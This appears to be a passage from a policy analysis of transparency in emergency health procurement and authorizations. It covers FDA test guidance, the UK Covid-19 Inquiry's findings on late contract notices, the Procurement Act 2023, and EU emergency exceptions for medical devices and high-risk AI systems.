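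The FDA also does not promise to report afterwards on the tests it allowed, for example by publishing how many failed review and which patients might need retesting. It says it will periodically reconsider the benefits and risks, but does not commit to publishing its conclusions. If FDA officials privately decided that the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits, as they did in the autumn of 2020, the public could again not hear about it for a year.

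None of the safeguards is compulsory. The FDA describes them as factors it "intends to consider", and the guidance binds neither the agency nor the companies. The agency may announce how long a policy will initially last, but it can extend that period and has set no maximum.

In the FDA's defence, the guidance mainly covers when to start and stop relaxing the rules. The agency plans to issue a separate document for each outbreak, setting out how well it expects tests to perform, and could require disclosure there. It may also say there that makers must still report problems with their tests, which it failed to make clear for much of the pandemic. But officials had five quieter years to draft a one-sentence request that makers post their validation data, and they would now be writing it in the first weeks of an outbreak, much as they wrote the March 2020 policy.

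### The British inquiry on late contracts

The most thorough account of emergency buying in Britain came from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which the government set up with legal power to compel evidence. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), published on 14 July 2026, covers procurement and draws on more than 250 witness statements and about 59,000 documents. Hallett, a former judge, chairs the inquiry.

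All four of the UK's governments, Hallett found, had broken the 30-day rule on contract award notices.

| Buyer | Direct awards for protective equipment | Notices that missed the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Social Care, England (to 7 October 2020) | 535 | 504 (94%) |
| NHS National Services Scotland | 74 | 59 (80%) |
| NHS Wales Shared Services Partnership | 35 | 9 of the 16 that auditors checked |
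| Business Services Organisation, Northern Ireland | 48 | 7 (15%) |

In Hallett's count, only 31 of 535 English contracts were on time. The High Court heard a much higher figure in the Good Law Project case, 303 of 520, which the department later admitted was too high. The two totals can't cover exactly the same contracts, but the difference between the on-time counts is too large for that to be the main explanation.

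Workload explains some of the delay, as the High Court had accepted. But the Welsh buyer had fewer contracts than the one in Northern Ireland and apparently published a much larger share of its notices late. A buyer with 35 contracts should have been able to publish its notices on time.

Hallett found no deliberate policy of neglecting publication. She thought the delays were understandable in the first weeks but less so as the pandemic went on. She wrote that, on a small number of occasions, the information came out only after freedom of information requests or threats of litigation. Foxglove and openDemocracy had much the same experience with the Data Store contracts.

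Some of the delays may have lasted two years. A submission from the UK Anti-Corruption Coalition, a group of campaigning organisations, includes an analysis of award notices that appeared only in June 2022, for contracts worth £4.8 billion awarded in April and May 2020 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). In February 2021, the High Court had declined to order the department to act because it had nearly caught up on publishing its notices. Either the court was wrong about that, or many of the late notices belonged to another buyer, possibly Supply Chain Coordination Ltd, the NHS's central purchasing company, which bought £5.2 billion worth of protective equipment.

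#### What secrecy did to trust

Officials had also set up a "High Priority Lane" for offers that came through ministers, members of Parliament and other senior people. Hallett found that these offers received favourable treatment, but found no evidence of corruption or cronyism in the final decisions to award contracts. She believes earlier publication would have reduced unfounded suspicion of officials, because people filled the "vacuum of information" with accusations.

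This is plausible, though nobody measured it. Earlier publication would also have revealed the advantage that well-connected suppliers had. Some people would have trusted the government less, but they would have had good reason to, and officials might have closed the lane sooner.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has withheld its chapter on PPE Medpro, a supplier under criminal investigation. The inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026) explains why, and states that the chapter will appear once any criminal proceedings have ended and the restriction order has been lifted. This roughly meets Dennis Thompson's standard for official secrets, since readers know that the chapter exists, why they can't see it and what has to happen before they can.

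#### Suppliers in China

The rules also had a large gap. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments did not have to publish an award notice if the supplier was based outside both the European Union and the countries that had signed a World Trade Organization agreement on public purchasing. China, which made much of the world's protective equipment, had not signed it.

The published information on the biggest Welsh contract for protective equipment named only the Welsh company that had arranged the deal, not the Chinese supplier. A reader would have thought that a large sum had gone to a business in Wales. In Scotland, buyers did not have to publish a contract's value until December 2024.

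Hallett recommends that every government in the UK publish award notices regardless of where the supplier is based, using a system that collects the details automatically. She does not ask buyers to publish how the goods performed. The department judged 3.86 billion items unfit to send to health and care workers, equal to nearly a fifth of the number it bought between March and June 2020. A hospital would learn more from a list of the faulty products than from the award notices for them.

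### Notices before, during and after a direct award

Parliament had already changed the rules for England, Wales and Northern Ireland through the Procurement Act 2023, which came into force in February 2025. A public body that wants to award a contract without competition must now normally publish three notices.

1. A *transparency notice* comes before the award and explains why the buyer is skipping competition.
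2. A *contract award notice* comes before the buyer signs the contract.
3. A *contract details notice* comes after signing, usually within 30 days.

Buyers publish the details notice after signing the contract, although Hallett describes the second and third the other way round. For example, the government signed a contract on 27 June 2025 for an expert report connected with the Covid-19 inquiry and published the notice, Cabinet Office's *Expert report* (2025), 16 days later.

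The first notice is the most important change for emergencies, because a rival supplier should now find out about a deal before it is final. The warning may be very short, since a buyer facing extreme urgency can sign as soon as it has published the award notice.

Buyers must also publish most contracts worth more than £5 million, and any later changes to them, with confidential passages removed. This addresses a problem with Palantir's Federated Data Platform contract, parts of which the NHS was still negotiating after signing it. A new Procurement Review Unit can investigate breaches, so the public no longer has to rely entirely on campaign groups with the money to sue.

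These duties still depend mainly on price. A contract for £1, like Palantir's first one, would probably fall below the thresholds however many patients' records it covered. After Hallett's report, Spotlight on Corruption's *Covid 19 Inquiry reveals scale of UK pandemic PPE procurement failure* set out campaigners' demands for lower thresholds and for expiry dates on emergency buying rules. Lower thresholds would reveal more small purchases but would not help much with data. To cover data, the duty would have to depend on what the supplier receives as well as what it charges.

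More notices also mean more work for the officials who failed to publish one notice per contract on time in 2020. The Act requires buyers to use a central website, but Scotland had required one for years and still published 80 per cent of its notices late. Unless computers fill in most of the forms, officials in the next emergency could publish three notices late for each contract instead of one.

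### Testing, vaccines and the government's answers

The inquiry published its seventh report, on testing, contact tracing and isolation, on 19 November 2026. The report covers events up to June 2022 and how to preserve research and laboratory capacity for future pandemics, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). Britain had a reliable test in January 2020, but it lacked coordinated laboratories to run it widely and halted most community testing by March. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reports the inquiry's finding that this left policymakers with limited data on how the virus was spreading and what symptoms it caused.

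The authorities had not collected enough evidence to publish, which is a different failure from withholding it. As with peramivir in 2009, a duty to publish would have been of little use. Authorities need the money and laboratories to collect evidence before such a duty can do much.

The government has to answer the inquiry in public. On 16 October 2026 it responded to the report on vaccines and treatments. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026) sets out what the government had done about each of five recommendations and where it planned to do more. The government also runs an online dashboard for following the recommendations, which it introduced in November 2025 and redesigned a year later, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025).

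A dashboard makes broken promises easier to notice, but the government runs it and has an interest in appearing to make progress. The inquiry is also monitoring progress, but only until it closes, and Hallett intends to publish her last report by summer 2027. She gave the UK's governments until July 2029 to connect their purchasing systems and set no deadline for the improvements in transparency, so the inquiry will probably have closed before anyone can judge the results.

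The inquiry has been a powerful form of later disclosure. It obtained internal emails and figures that the High Court never saw. Inquiries can help establish why officials acted as they did, but a government has to choose to set one up, and the findings usually come too late to warn a hospital about faulty gowns. This inquiry's procurement report appeared six years after the contracts it examined.

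### The European Union's two exceptions

EU law has emergency exceptions for medical devices and for artificial intelligence. Article 59 of the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) lets a national authority authorize a device that has not completed the usual assessment. Article 46 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides a similar exception for *high-risk* AI systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban.

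| | Devices: Article 59 | High-risk AI: Article 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can grant it | The national device authority | The national authority that supervises AI products on the market |
| Grounds | Public health, or patients' safety or health | Public security, life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure |
| Time limit on a national permission | None in the article | A limited period while the assessment continues |
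| Whom the authority must tell | The European Commission and the other member states, unless the device is for a single patient | The European Commission and the other member states |
| Must it tell the public? | No | No |

The AI exception is stricter than the device rule in some ways. The authority must conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, so the exception postpones the formal assessment without lowering the standard. The Commission and other governments then have 15 days to object. Under the device rule, the authority needs only a justified request and a good public health reason. The Commission can then extend a national permission to the whole EU for a limited time and attach conditions.

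Both articles require reporting to other authorities but not later disclosure to the public. The reporting is useful because a Dutch regulator who learns that Belgium has allowed an untested ventilator can ask why. But neither article gives a patient in Belgium the right to learn that the ventilator was allowed without the assessment, or to see the evidence that persuaded the authority.

An authority can still choose to publish. Germany's device regulator published a list of the COVID-19 self-tests that it had let onto the market under a national exception in 2021. Shoppers could check the list to help them avoid illegal tests, but a listing was little evidence that a test was accurate.

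The device rule applies to most medical AI. Under Article 46, AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, including the Medical Device Regulation, is eligible only for the exceptions in those laws. Software like CLEWICU is a medical device, so a hospital that wanted to use it in an emergency before the usual assessment would need a permission under Article 59. The separate regulation on diagnostics has a nearly identical exception for tests.

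Some AI used in health care is not a medical device. The AI Act classes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency as high-risk in their own right, and any that did not count as devices would fall under Article 46. The public might learn slightly more about these systems, because Article 46 lifts the assessment but not the separate duty to register them in an EU database, most of which is public. The entry might not show that a system had skipped the assessment.

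The device exception is already in use. The EU brought it forward to April 2020 because of the pandemic, a year before most of the regulation applied. The AI exception will matter only when the requirements for high-risk systems take effect. The AI Act originally set that date as August 2026 for systems it lists by use, such as emergency triage, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

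The delay gives the EU time to add a public notice to either article before the AI rules are fully in force. The EU already requires more disclosure for medicines. Under Regulation 2022/123, the European Medicines Agency must publish the clinical data behind the medicines it handles in a recognised emergency. In a new viral emergency, Europeans could therefore expect to read the trial results for an emergency drug within months, but they would have no similar right to see accuracy figures for software used to predict which patients might need a ventilator.
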